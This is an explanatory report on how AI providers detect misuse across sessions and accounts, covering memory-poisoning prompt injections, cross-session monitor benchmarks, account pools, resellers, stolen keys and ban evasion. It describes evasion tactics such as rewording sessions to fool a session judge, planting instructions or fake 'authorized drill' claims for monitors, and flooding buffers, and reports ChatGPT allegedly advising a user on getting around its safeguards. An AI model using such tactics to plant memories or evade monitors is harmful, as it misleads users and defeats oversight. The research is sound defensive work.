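A provider can only inspect what it holds or receives. A programming agent such as Claude Code can work in a folder on the user's computer, where its instructions, notes and results are ordinary files. The agent's software sends some text from these files to the model with each request. The rest of the folder, including the assembled product, may never leave the computer.

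Anthropic could quote a file from the "Deadshot" operator's private platform because the platform had to give Claude the file's instructions for Claude to follow them. The provider does not see material that the attacker prepares or assembles elsewhere. Anthropic also investigated a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic and concluded from its reused templates and standing instructions that the operators had done most of their planning before they sent Claude any prompts.

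Banning an account also leaves a local store intact. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts and kept a fake-news routine in a program that asked Claude for fixed batches of headlines, stories and image descriptions. The operator could therefore lose an account and still have the routine. Ordinary users can also move a project's history between AI services, using Claude's experimental feature for exporting and importing memories.

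Providers could in principle ship software that inspects the local folder. But the person it was meant to watch would control the computer it ran on, and could remove the software or keep the important files somewhere else.

### When the user is the victim

Harmful text in a user's stored memory sometimes comes from someone else. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the assistant reads while doing a legitimate task. If the assistant saves those instructions as a memory, they can affect later sessions that no longer include the original source.

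Pulipaka and colleagues tested this with 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory about the user. The documents included news articles, legal filings and code. Some of the false memories concerned opinions or preferences, such as liking a particular brand, while 200 were meant to change what an agent does. The attacker could alter a document but could not see the user's memory or take part in later conversations. The researchers measured separately whether the assistant stored the memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it.

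The table gives their results, in percent, for the memories meant to change an agent's actions. The "stored" column covers models that write their own memories. The other two columns cover later tasks related to the false memory, and "acted on" counts only cases in which the model had received that memory.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
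| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |

The models differed most in how often they stored these memories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved them, but it usually acted on those it did save. The retrieval rate fell to between 13% and 18% on unrelated tasks. On related tasks, the complete attack, with all stages combined, succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model.

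The storage rates also depend on the product around the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the real websites, and both ChatGPT and Claude stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. These attacks had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the results confirm that the problem exists in live products but not how common it is.

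Defences worked unevenly. An automatically refined instruction not to form memories from outside content cut the storage rate for false preferences and beliefs to 6.2% on Kimi-K2.6, but an attack adapted to this defence raised the rate to 64.6%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same defence kept the rate at zero against both the original and adapted attacks.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines who is harmed and whether anyone would notice. Its 288 cases cover harm to the user, to the owner of the workspace or project, and to outsiders who depend on the agent's decisions. In one case, an imported note names the wrong company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and the agent saves this as a rule. Someone then removes the note. When the user asks for a routine expense summary in a new session, the agent delivers a complete summary with the wrong recipient.

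The researchers ran two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had stored a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks. In about 56% of later tasks, on average, it followed the rule, finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would have had little reason to investigate.

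These rates exclude cases where the agent never stored the rule. The test also made storage easier, since the opening task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention. A smaller experiment with Claude Haiku 5.5 included every attempt. The agent later favoured the attacker's choice in 42.5% of cases after reading planted text and in 40% after seeing a planted image, compared with 2.5% after a clean image. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues placed four unrelated sessions between the planting and the test, which reduced the share of agents following the rule by only five percentage points.

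Poisoned memory can lead a provider that searches stored memory for misuse to blame the wrong person. An instruction to send files to an outside address looks the same whether the user wrote it or a web page planted it, so the provider might ban the victim's account.

Telling the two apart requires a record of where each memory came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that labels outside text when an agent saves it and restores the label when a later session retrieves it. If the agent then does something risky, such as sending an email, the tool checks whether the labelled text appears in the message, even in paraphrase. If it doesn't, the tool replaces the outside text with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still have taken the same action. On the team's own set of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had a precision of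 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%. Because it works from logs after the event, it can help clear a user but can't prevent the risky action.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, with a graph that links prompts, skills, tools and long-term memory to the agent's later actions. An auditor can trace a suspicious action back to the text that led to it. The team reconstructed four staged attacks on OpenClaw this way, including one that began with a poisoned memory. Four attacks are too few to estimate how often the method would work.

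Both methods need detailed records of what the agent read, stored and did, and NeuroTaint also uses the model's intermediate reasoning. The company that runs the agent can collect all of this. A model provider that only answers requests from someone else's agent may never see a planted sentence enter the database.

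## Detecting accumulation within one account

Even when one person uses a single account, a provider needs software to find the few relevant messages in a long history. Published designs differ mainly in what information they keep between sessions.

### What a monitor keeps

| Design | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Session judge | At most a verdict on each session | Misses projects in which every session looks harmless |
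| Full-log reader | Every message, in order | Overlooks a few important messages among many ordinary ones |
| Bounded buffer | A fixed number of the most suspicious fragments | Drops fragments that look ordinary when they arrive |
| Capability inventory | A checklist of harmful components the user has obtained | Covers only attacks that experts have listed in advance |

Session judges can now be quite effective against attacks that are visible within a session. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe, a small classifier that classifies text using the numbers a model computes internally while processing it. Testers had at least one unflagged success on 77 of 88 harmful behaviours without monitoring, and on 16 with the probe running. But the probe monitors each conversation separately.

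### Single sessions and full logs

CSTM-Bench, a benchmark Azarafrooz published in April 2026, compares a session judge, a full-log reader and a bounded buffer. All three run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so differences in their results should come mostly from what the model reads.

Each scenario involves a company's AI agent with a written policy, such as a customer-support agent that must not reveal internal systems. The 26 attack types include gradually stealing credentials and asking a long series of innocent questions that together reveal a company's structure. Most target the organization that runs the agent, whereas a decomposition attacker wants the assistant's answers for use elsewhere. In both cases, the monitor has to connect messages from different sessions.

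The benchmark has two versions, or splits, of 54 scenarios each. Each split contains one attack of each type, 14 scenarios of ordinary work, and 14 of harmless work that resembles an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals that ends with one more request for approval. A split has roughly 1,100 sessions, but only 109 messages belong to an attack.

In the original split, every attack has at least one session that the session judge flags by itself. To make the other split, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the 113 sessions that the judge had flagged, with up to six attempts at each. It had to preserve concrete details such as file paths and tool names. The judge passed 90 of the reworded sessions, which left 12 of the 26 attacks with no session that it would flag. (The paper also gives this number as 14, but its results table supports 12.)

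| Design | Attacks found, original wording | Attacks found, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, attack-like work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-item buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The session judge found every attack in the original split, partly because it flagged scenarios readily. It also flagged nine of the 14 harmless scenarios that resembled attacks.

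The full-log reader had all the information, and its longest input filled less than 15% of the model's context window. It still missed three attacks that the session judge caught in the original split, and six in the reworded one. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution, meaning that a few revealing messages in a long record of normal work look like noise. *Classifier Context Rot* supports this explanation, finding that Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed a coding agent's dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Long inputs can also cause false alarms. In *Paranoid Monitors*, standard monitors gave harmless logs higher suspicion scores than malicious ones once the logs exceeded 30,000 tokens.

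A full log also lets the attacker address the monitor. Text scattered over several harmless-looking sessions can form an instruction to the monitor once the software joins the sessions. An attacker can also add a final session claiming that everything before it was an authorized drill. If a monitor withdraws its alarm because of such a claim, CSTM-Bench counts the attack as missed.

The buffer kept the 50 messages that ranked highest on a measure of surprise, and the model read only those. This method found the most attacks after the rewording and raised the fewest false alarms. Of the 14 attacks that at least one session gave away, it found 13 and the full-log reader found eight. Of the 12 in which every session looked innocent, it found six and the full-log reader found five. The buffer therefore helped mainly by preventing the loss of revealing sessions, and it hardly improved detection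 when there were none.

Azarafrooz asks readers to treat every figure as only an indication of direction, because the margins of error are wider than most of the differences. Models from one company played every role, their instructions were first drafts, and the model reading the buffer had separate instructions. The rewording targeted the session judge. An attacker who knew about the buffer could try to make the important messages less surprising, and the buffer missed one attack this way, which the full-log reader found.

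### Choosing which fragments to keep

Brown and colleagues (2025) tested defences that follow each user across sessions, using a test-building method they call Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. The harmful prompts were fragments of biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the harmless ones were fragments of ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer freely. Both kinds concern the same field, so a monitor can't tell them apart by topic alone.

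Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 on individual fragments and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Training on a fifth of the test's own prompts raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, but the classifier still had trouble with individual fragments.

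The simplest way to give a monitor some history is a rolling window of the user's latest prompts, about 30 in this case. This worked when half of an attacker's prompts were harmful. But an attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of the window.

As an alternative, Brown and colleagues kept a buffer of the 30 prompts with the highest harm scores from the user's entire history. A model then read those prompts together, and if it found misuse, the system refused the user's later requests. In tests with histories of 10 to 400 prompts, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama 3 70B. The larger model seems to have been better at connecting the fragments when it read them together.

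The buffer relies on harmful fragments scoring at least slightly higher for harm than the user's other prompts. This was usually true in the test, but may not be for an attacker whose other prompts also score high, such as a security professional whose everyday questions would fill the 30 places.

Precision was low. At settings that caught 90% of harmful users, only 13% to 19% of the flags were correct, which means roughly four to seven innocent users for every attacker. (The columns labelled as false positive rates in the same table are actually 100% minus precision, so they don't show what share of innocent users the monitor flagged.)

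Precision hardly changed as the share of harmful prompts fell from one in ten to one in 4,000. The rarest setting is hard to interpret, however, so this may not show strong resistance to filler. An attacker who sends one harmful prompt in 4,000 would usually have sent none in a history of 400 prompts. If the histories were no longer than in the main test, a monitor could catch 90% of such attackers only by flagging nearly everyone.

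### Magnet's inventory of components

A buffer has to decide whether a fragment matters when it arrives, before the rest of the project exists. Isak and Dressman built Magnet to postpone that decision. It works in four steps:

1. Experts divide each attack they are worried about into the components it requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions.
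2. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs, but not the user's prompts. It writes a binary vector, a row of digits with a 1 for every listed component that the session produced and a 0 for every other.
3. Magnet combines the user's vectors with a bitwise OR. In each position, the result is 1 if any session had a 1 there.
4. It flags the user once the combined inventory contains a set fraction of the components required for any one attack.

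The inventory is *V* = *v*₁ OR *v*₂ OR … OR *v*ₙ, where *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the session vectors. Suppose an attack requires five components, A to E, and the provider sets the threshold at 80%.

| Session | What the assistant produces | Session vector (A B C D E) | Inventory afterwards | Share of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and C | 1 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| 2 | A holiday itinerary | 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
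| 3 | C again | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 0 | 40% |
| 4 | B and D | 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 | 80% |

Magnet flags the user after session 4, although no session produced more than two components. The holiday session doesn't weaken the evidence, and Magnet counts component C only once, whereas a running total would have counted it twice. The flag also comes with an explanation that an investigator can check, which is that this user has obtained four of the five components of a particular attack.

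Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with a session judge and a compression detector on 336 scenarios, using Gemini 3.5 Flash for all three. The compression detector resembles Azarafrooz's buffer, but it keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. The table includes F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Magnet's precision can be calculated from its recall and F1.

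| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session judge | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compression | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

The session judge caught about 75 of the 168 attacks, compression about 121 and Magnet about 126. Carrying evidence across sessions therefore caught about 50 more attacks, while using an inventory instead of a buffer caught only about five more, a gap that could easily be due to the choice of scenarios. The test is good evidence for looking across sessions, but only weak evidence that an inventory is the best way to do it.

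Isak and Dressman also tried to hide the attacks by adding harmless sessions. This had little effect on any of the detectors, even though they describe dilution as a weakness of compression in the paper's introduction. In another test, they took 100 attacks and repeated the messages of one attack session up to 25 times, so that the copies would crowd other evidence out of the 20-message buffer.

| Copies of the session | Recall, compression | Recall, Magnet |
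|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

Compression failed badly at 20 copies and above, as expected when the copies outnumber the places in the buffer. Below that, the results were erratic. Compression improved with five copies and beat Magnet with 15 copies. Magnet's recall varied by 11 points, even though duplicates cannot make an OR lose a component. The variation must come from another part of the process, most likely the language model that fills in the vectors.

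Errors by that model matter more as an account gets older, because the OR makes every mistaken 1 permanent. Suppose the model wrongly credits each of the five components in one harmless session out of 200, and its errors are independent. After 400 harmless sessions, a user would have about an 86% chance of being recorded as holding at least four of the five. Removing old entries after a few months would reduce the problem, but it would also help an attacker who is willing to wait. The 336 scenarios don't measure how often this would happen to people who have used an assistant every day for years.

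The design has other limits, most of which Isak and Dressman acknowledge. They tested it on only two kinds of harm, phishing and incendiary devices. The detector can't recognize an attack that nobody has added to its list. They assumed that the attacker keeps one user ID and doesn't adapt to the detector, and they left out assistants with persistent memory. The inventory also counts only what this assistant supplied, so an attacker who gets some components from a website or an open model might collect them all without ever reaching the threshold.

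### When to raise the alarm

Magnet's threshold determines who gets flagged and when. At 40%, Magnet would have flagged the user in the example after the first session, along with many people who have no interest in the attack. At 100%, it would have flagged the user only after the assistant had provided the last component.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) measured this kind of timing. Its benchmark has about 6,200 records of AI agents at work and includes both decomposition attacks and prompt injections. Each record covers one conversation, so the benchmark doesn't test memory across sessions, but it does show how well monitors follow a project that develops step by step.

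For each harmful record, the researchers defined a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one record, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out the stolen data at message 68. A first flag between messages 25 and 68 counts as well timed.

Monitors were much better at detecting decomposition attacks than at timing their flags. With a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor running on Google's Gemma 4 detected 78.4% of the attacks when it read only the agent's current message, and 95.6% when it read the whole conversation so far. But the whole-conversation monitor placed its first flag inside the target window in only 16.6% of cases. Across 17 monitor configurations, the best one on Gemma did so in 49.5% of cases. Nearly all the badly timed flags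 were too early.

An early flag may be correct. The whole-conversation monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful step, and only one of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected followed a conversation with no harmful content. Early flags are useful if the provider responds by watching the account more closely, but ending the session may stop people who are still doing something permissible. A false positive rate of 10% would also be far too high for automatic penalties, because harmful conversations are so rare.

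Refusals caused a different kind of error. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations but had the agent refuse at the point where it would have begun to do harm. On most models, monitors that were supposed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Such a flag is wrong if the monitor is meant to track the help users receive, but not if it is meant to track what they ask for.

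One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in the benchmark, and language models labelled where the harm began, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real conversations.

### Capability, intent and the honest specialist

Magnet tracks only what the assistant gives users. Isak and Dressman argue that intent is a poor basis for detection because it has to be inferred from prompts, and anyone can claim to be a student working on a class project. An attacker with one convincing story gets past an intent monitor, but the artifacts the assistant produces are harder to disguise.

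Results from the other benchmarks support part of this argument. In CSTM-Bench, the reworded sessions presented the attacker's steps as scheduled tests or approved exercises but kept the same file paths and tool names. The session judge and the full-log reader both missed nearly half of the attacks they had caught before the rewording. Pramod and colleagues compared a monitor that judged the content of a conversation with one that judged the agent's actions. The two were almost equal on decomposition attacks, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.952. On prompt injections, where the user is innocent, the content monitor was close to chance at 0.521, while the action monitor reached 0.985.

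Prompts contain some evidence of intent. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* found that leading models could distinguish malicious from benign intentions with up to 86% accuracy on a set of 50 divided tasks. Ignoring this evidence mostly hurts honest users.

A security trainer preparing a phishing exercise for her employer needs a realistic login page, a persuasive email and a link between them, so Magnet would produce the same inventory for her as for a criminal. Better extraction wouldn't change this, because she has obtained those components. Her stated purpose might clear her, but Magnet doesn't use it. The same problem applies to a student who collects the parts of an attack to write about defending against it.

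This limits how precise a capability monitor can be, however well it works. Suppose 10 accounts out of 10,000 belong to attackers who have collected a complete set of components, and 50 belong to trainers, researchers and students who have done the same. A monitor that recognizes every component will flag all 60, and its precision will be 17%. Raising that figure requires evidence other than the components.

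Isak and Dressman's experiment could not reveal this problem, because its harmless scenarios were everyday ChatGPT conversations and failed attacks. Magnet's precision of about 95% is therefore little evidence of how it would treat a security trainer. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, argue that tests of stateful monitors should include harmless users who ask for the same capabilities as the attackers. Otherwise, a monitor can appear to detect attackers when it is blocking a capability for everyone. They collected 11,393 harmless requests to match the components of 91 harmful tasks. But their harmless users never gather all the components of one task, so even this test leaves out the trainer, who needs all of them.

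How well accumulated requests distinguish attackers from legitimate users depends on the attack. Few people have an ordinary reason to collect every part of an incendiary device, so doing so would be strong evidence of misuse. But some people build phishing pages and the emails that go with them as part of their jobs. A provider could set a higher threshold for categories like phishing, but a legitimate specialist may need all the same components as an attacker, in which case no threshold would separate the two.

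Isak and Dressman propose that providers record intent separately from capability, so that each organization can decide how to combine the two. A separate record would also preserve evidence that the inventory misses, such as an openly harmful request that the assistant refused. But it doesn't settle how to treat a claim that nobody can check. Attackers will write "I'm a student" if it lowers suspicion, but ignoring the claim leaves real students under suspicion.

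Evidence that is hard to fake would be more useful, such as a verified university account or an employer's confirmation that it ordered the exercise. Without such evidence, a full inventory is a better reason to investigate a user than to ban them. If the provider has kept the session vectors and the transcripts, an investigator can go directly to the sessions that supplied each component and read what the user was doing.

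## When an account is not one person

A monitor such as Magnet, which adds up what each user has obtained, works only if an account's history is one person's history. In 2026, investigators at AI and security companies described many accounts that didn't meet this condition. Some actors had spread one project over thousands of accounts. Others shared an account with strangers or used a stolen key, so their requests appeared in someone else's history.

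### One actor with thousands of accounts

The largest pools of accounts that Anthropic has described were used for distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic says several Chinese companies distilled Claude without permission, through networks of fraudulent accounts. Operators affiliated with Alibaba used two main pools, the first of which had nearly 5,000 accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from these operators between May and July 2026.

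A pool of accounts splits one campaign into thousands of separate histories. How suspicious each history looks depends on how thinly the operator spreads the traffic. The last column of this table divides Anthropic's traffic figures by its account figures, which assumes that the accounts shared the work evenly.

| Company Anthropic names | Accounts | Traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
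| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3 million exchanges in 10 days | About 1,100 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million exchanges in a day | About 860 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in 10 days | About 6 |

A rule that flags unusually heavy use might catch the accounts in the first two rows, although a busy programming agent can also send hundreds of requests a day. An account that sends six requests a day looks like a casual user's.

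Someone who split a harmful task over such a pool would leave even less in each history. With 5,000 accounts, each of the dozen or fewer sub-questions in the 2025 biology benchmark's attack could come from a different account. If Magnet's list for an attack had five components, each from a different account, no account's inventory would exceed 20%. Anthropic doesn't report that the distillers, who wanted training data, did anything like this. But their pools show that a well-funded group can get thousands of accounts.

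### Many customers behind one account

In another case, Anthropic found an account used to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory. The application proposed to find viral genes that shut down a host's defences, and to confirm that deleting one of them weakens the virus in mice. Claude helped with the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the dosing. The classifiers didn't block the work, because its stated aim was to make the virus less harmful.

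The account was a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, though it looked like a biologist's. Those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour on the grant application.

Pooling evidence by account can produce a false alarm when a relay's customers share an account. Suppose an attack has five components, and any one customer has a 5% chance of obtaining each of them for ordinary reasons. A monitor that flags anyone with at least four would flag about three customers in 100,000. If 13 of them shared an account and their requests were independent, the monitor would have about a 17% chance of flagging it, even though nobody behind the account would have collected more than one or two components. The relay could also hide a real attacker, whose few revealing messages would sit among tens of thousands from other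 people.

Some people use a relay without knowing it. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests from customers of its own model, Kimi, to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. One customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they asked for an analysis of camera footage of one person's movements in Chengdu. The request reached Anthropic through a fraudulent account unconnected to the customer, so banning the account would not have identified them.

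### Work done under a stolen key

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, some of which included people's political opinions.

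The hacktivist's software switched between keys belonging to different businesses, so its requests were mixed with the owners' own. An account-level monitor would have found part of an intrusion in each business's history and no history for the hacktivist. A provider that acted on one of these histories alone would cut off a victim. The owner's normal traffic also makes the misuse harder to detect.

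Anthropic says a stolen key gives a criminal something to sell, computing power at someone else's expense, and cover. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The thieves took these keys from Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic says nobody compromised its own systems.

Stolen keys are less effective against checks on single conversations. The hacktivist had Claude develop and debug an exploit for website software in one session, and a per-conversation monitor would have received that text whichever key was used. Anthropic doesn't say whether any automated check flagged the work during the month.

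The owner may notice before the provider does, because the owner gets the bill. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that a software architect found $25,000 of unauthorized use in April 2026, and that another organization's bill came to nearly $1 million before anyone discovered the fraud. An attacker who needs only a few dozen answers would add too little to the bill for anyone to notice.

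### The market for access

Few attackers need to build a relay or steal a key themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing supply of software that registers accounts automatically, pools them and relays requests through them. Both state-backed and criminal groups use it. One China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia used a tool that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. When accounts are pooled across providers, each provider has only part of the history, even if it correctly links all of its own accounts.

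Google's researchers recommend that providers analyse network data linked to the services that combine accounts. But a company may use the same software as a gateway for all its API keys because that makes them easier to manage, so a gateway by itself doesn't prove abuse.

Okta, which sells login and identity software, studied the sellers and found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions. Some buyers want cheap tokens, some live where the provider doesn't offer its service, and some want to stay anonymous. One reseller said it collected accounts with free promotional credit and assigned each request to one of them without showing the customer which one. A configuration error revealed that the reseller had 881 users, 872 of them active. A relay like this can therefore spread one customer's project over several accounts and mix it with other people's work.

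Most people who buy access through a reseller may only want to pay less, but their traffic helps hide anyone who wants to do harm. The reseller can also read and sell their prompts. Anthropic describes one group that advertised cheap Claude access, sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

Stolen access is for sale too. Kirk, a director at Okta, analysed a file of stolen data that appeared on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries and included dozens of valid API keys and thousands of unexpired session tokens, which keep a user logged in without a password. But many of those tokens were general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so their number doesn't show how many AI accounts the thieves could use.

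Okta's figures indicate that a market exists but don't reliably measure its size. The company sells products to prevent this kind of fraud, and it looked at only a few sellers. Its two publications also both report more than 105,000 automated attempts to register with an AI video service, but one gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026 and the other as a single month.

### What happens after a ban

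A ban does little to stop an actor who has spare accounts. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to the second. The operator of a platform for virologists, which had used zero data retention to hide its content, regained access within days of a ban in May 2026.

Providers therefore search for related accounts. Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in a proxy network, then tries to attribute the whole network to an organization instead of banning accounts one by one. The orthopoxvirus relay was linked to a banned account farm because its operator logged in through proxies that the farm had also used.

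But a shared proxy may identify only the supplier of the accounts, and one supplier can have several customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had treated everything in the pool as one actor's history, it would have merged the work of three companies. To tell the companies apart, it needs evidence from the requests themselves, such as the fixed instruction that Alibaba's software added to each of its requests.

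A wide search can also flag innocent users. OpenAI lets people appeal if they think it has deactivated their account in error. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on the company's community forum, a support employee mentions a "mass suspension event" and tells a user that support staff can't reverse or reopen a final appeal decision. A wrongly banned user may therefore depend heavily on a single appeal, though this one complaint doesn't show that the ban was wrong.

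### The second account in Tumbler Ridge

A banned user can return without a pool or a reseller. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she got around the ban with a second account, CP24 (2026) reported.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the first account for extensive descriptions of gun violence scenarios, according to Mother Jones (2026). Employees debated whether to tell the police. Company leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, so OpenAI banned the account without referring the case to the police.

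How the company reached that decision is in dispute. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), survivors and witnesses who are suing OpenAI allege that its investigators recommended alerting the police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. In the same article, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part.

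OpenAI already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it missed her second account. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI discovered the account after her name became public and then shared it with the police. Futurism reports that, according to the plaintiffs, the account used her real name. O'Leary doesn't say so, although the timing would fit a search by name. Even if the plaintiffs are right, a name is weak evidence for an automatic ban, because many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users share a name with somebody else and a banned user can type a different one.

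OpenAI hadn't linked the accounts, so the flags on the first could not count against the second. In September 2026, Mother Jones published what it said were her chats, including advice ChatGPT gave her through the second account on getting around its own safeguards. The Canadian Press reported in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. If the chats are genuine, there may have been a second failure, because a monitor that judged each conversation alone should have flagged some of them. The government of British Columbia, which is also suing, says OpenAI refused to give it the chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

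By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. It can now judge a risk to be imminent even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the first account today, it would refer it to the police. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags, and better detection of returning users, giving priority to the most dangerous. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a ban may include closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to stop new ones.

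The change to police referrals may matter more than better detection of returning users, because the police can look for the person whatever account she opens next, while a ban stops only one account. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. It is also unclear how much the detection system has improved, because O'Leary didn't say how many banned users return or how many of them OpenAI catches.

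### What identity checks prove

Providers can ask for stronger evidence of who is behind an account, but each kind proves something narrower than who is typing.

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom it can exclude | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Someone has a card that works | People without a bank card | The card is stolen or disposable |
| Device and network signals | Two accounts probably share equipment or a connection | People on shared computers or networks, and users of privacy tools | A proxy hides the link, or strangers share one |
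| Passkey (a login credential tied to a device) | Someone has the registered device | People without a suitable device | A thief takes over a session after login |
| Government ID and live selfie | A person with that document completed the check | People without papers, or with good reason not to hand them over | Someone else uses the account afterwards |
| Trusted access (approval to use restricted capabilities) | A person or institution has passed a review | Independent researchers and people at little-known institutions | The approved user has harmful aims, or loses control of the access |

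A well-funded group can get around payment and network checks for thousands of accounts. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual payment cards and home internet connections to obscure who was behind it. Crude network signals also match too many honest users. Okta reports that Anthropic built a fingerprinting system to detect account abuse in Asian time zones, and later said it would remove it because it had developed other methods.

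Okta recommends that AI companies require passkeys at registration, and says it has not yet seen a passkey used in any fraudulent sign-up campaign it tracks. That is weak evidence that passkeys would stop such campaigns, since fraudsters have little reason to deal with them while other services don't require them. Okta, which sells passkey support, accepts that a determined person could still create an account by hand, but passkeys would mainly make it expensive to create thousands of accounts.

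Document checks go further. In April 2026, Anthropic said it would verify some new accounts through Persona, a company that asks for a government ID and a live selfie. Anthropic can also require verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Verification makes large pools of accounts harder to maintain, because each account needs a person willing to show their face and ID. It is less effective against someone who needs only two or three accounts and can pay or persuade others to open them.

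Criminals already defeat identity checks on other services. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor who automated the process of passing them on exchanges and marketplaces, then stored the verified accounts for later use. In a separate scheme, the actor tricked victims into completing a genuine check and then took over their verified sessions. A stolen session token also lets a thief into an account after the owner has passed every check.

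Trusted-access programs are meant for people like the security trainer who needs every component of a phishing exercise. A provider can restrict a capability for the public but open it to users whose work it has reviewed. Anthropic argues that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work that could be used for either medicine or weapons.

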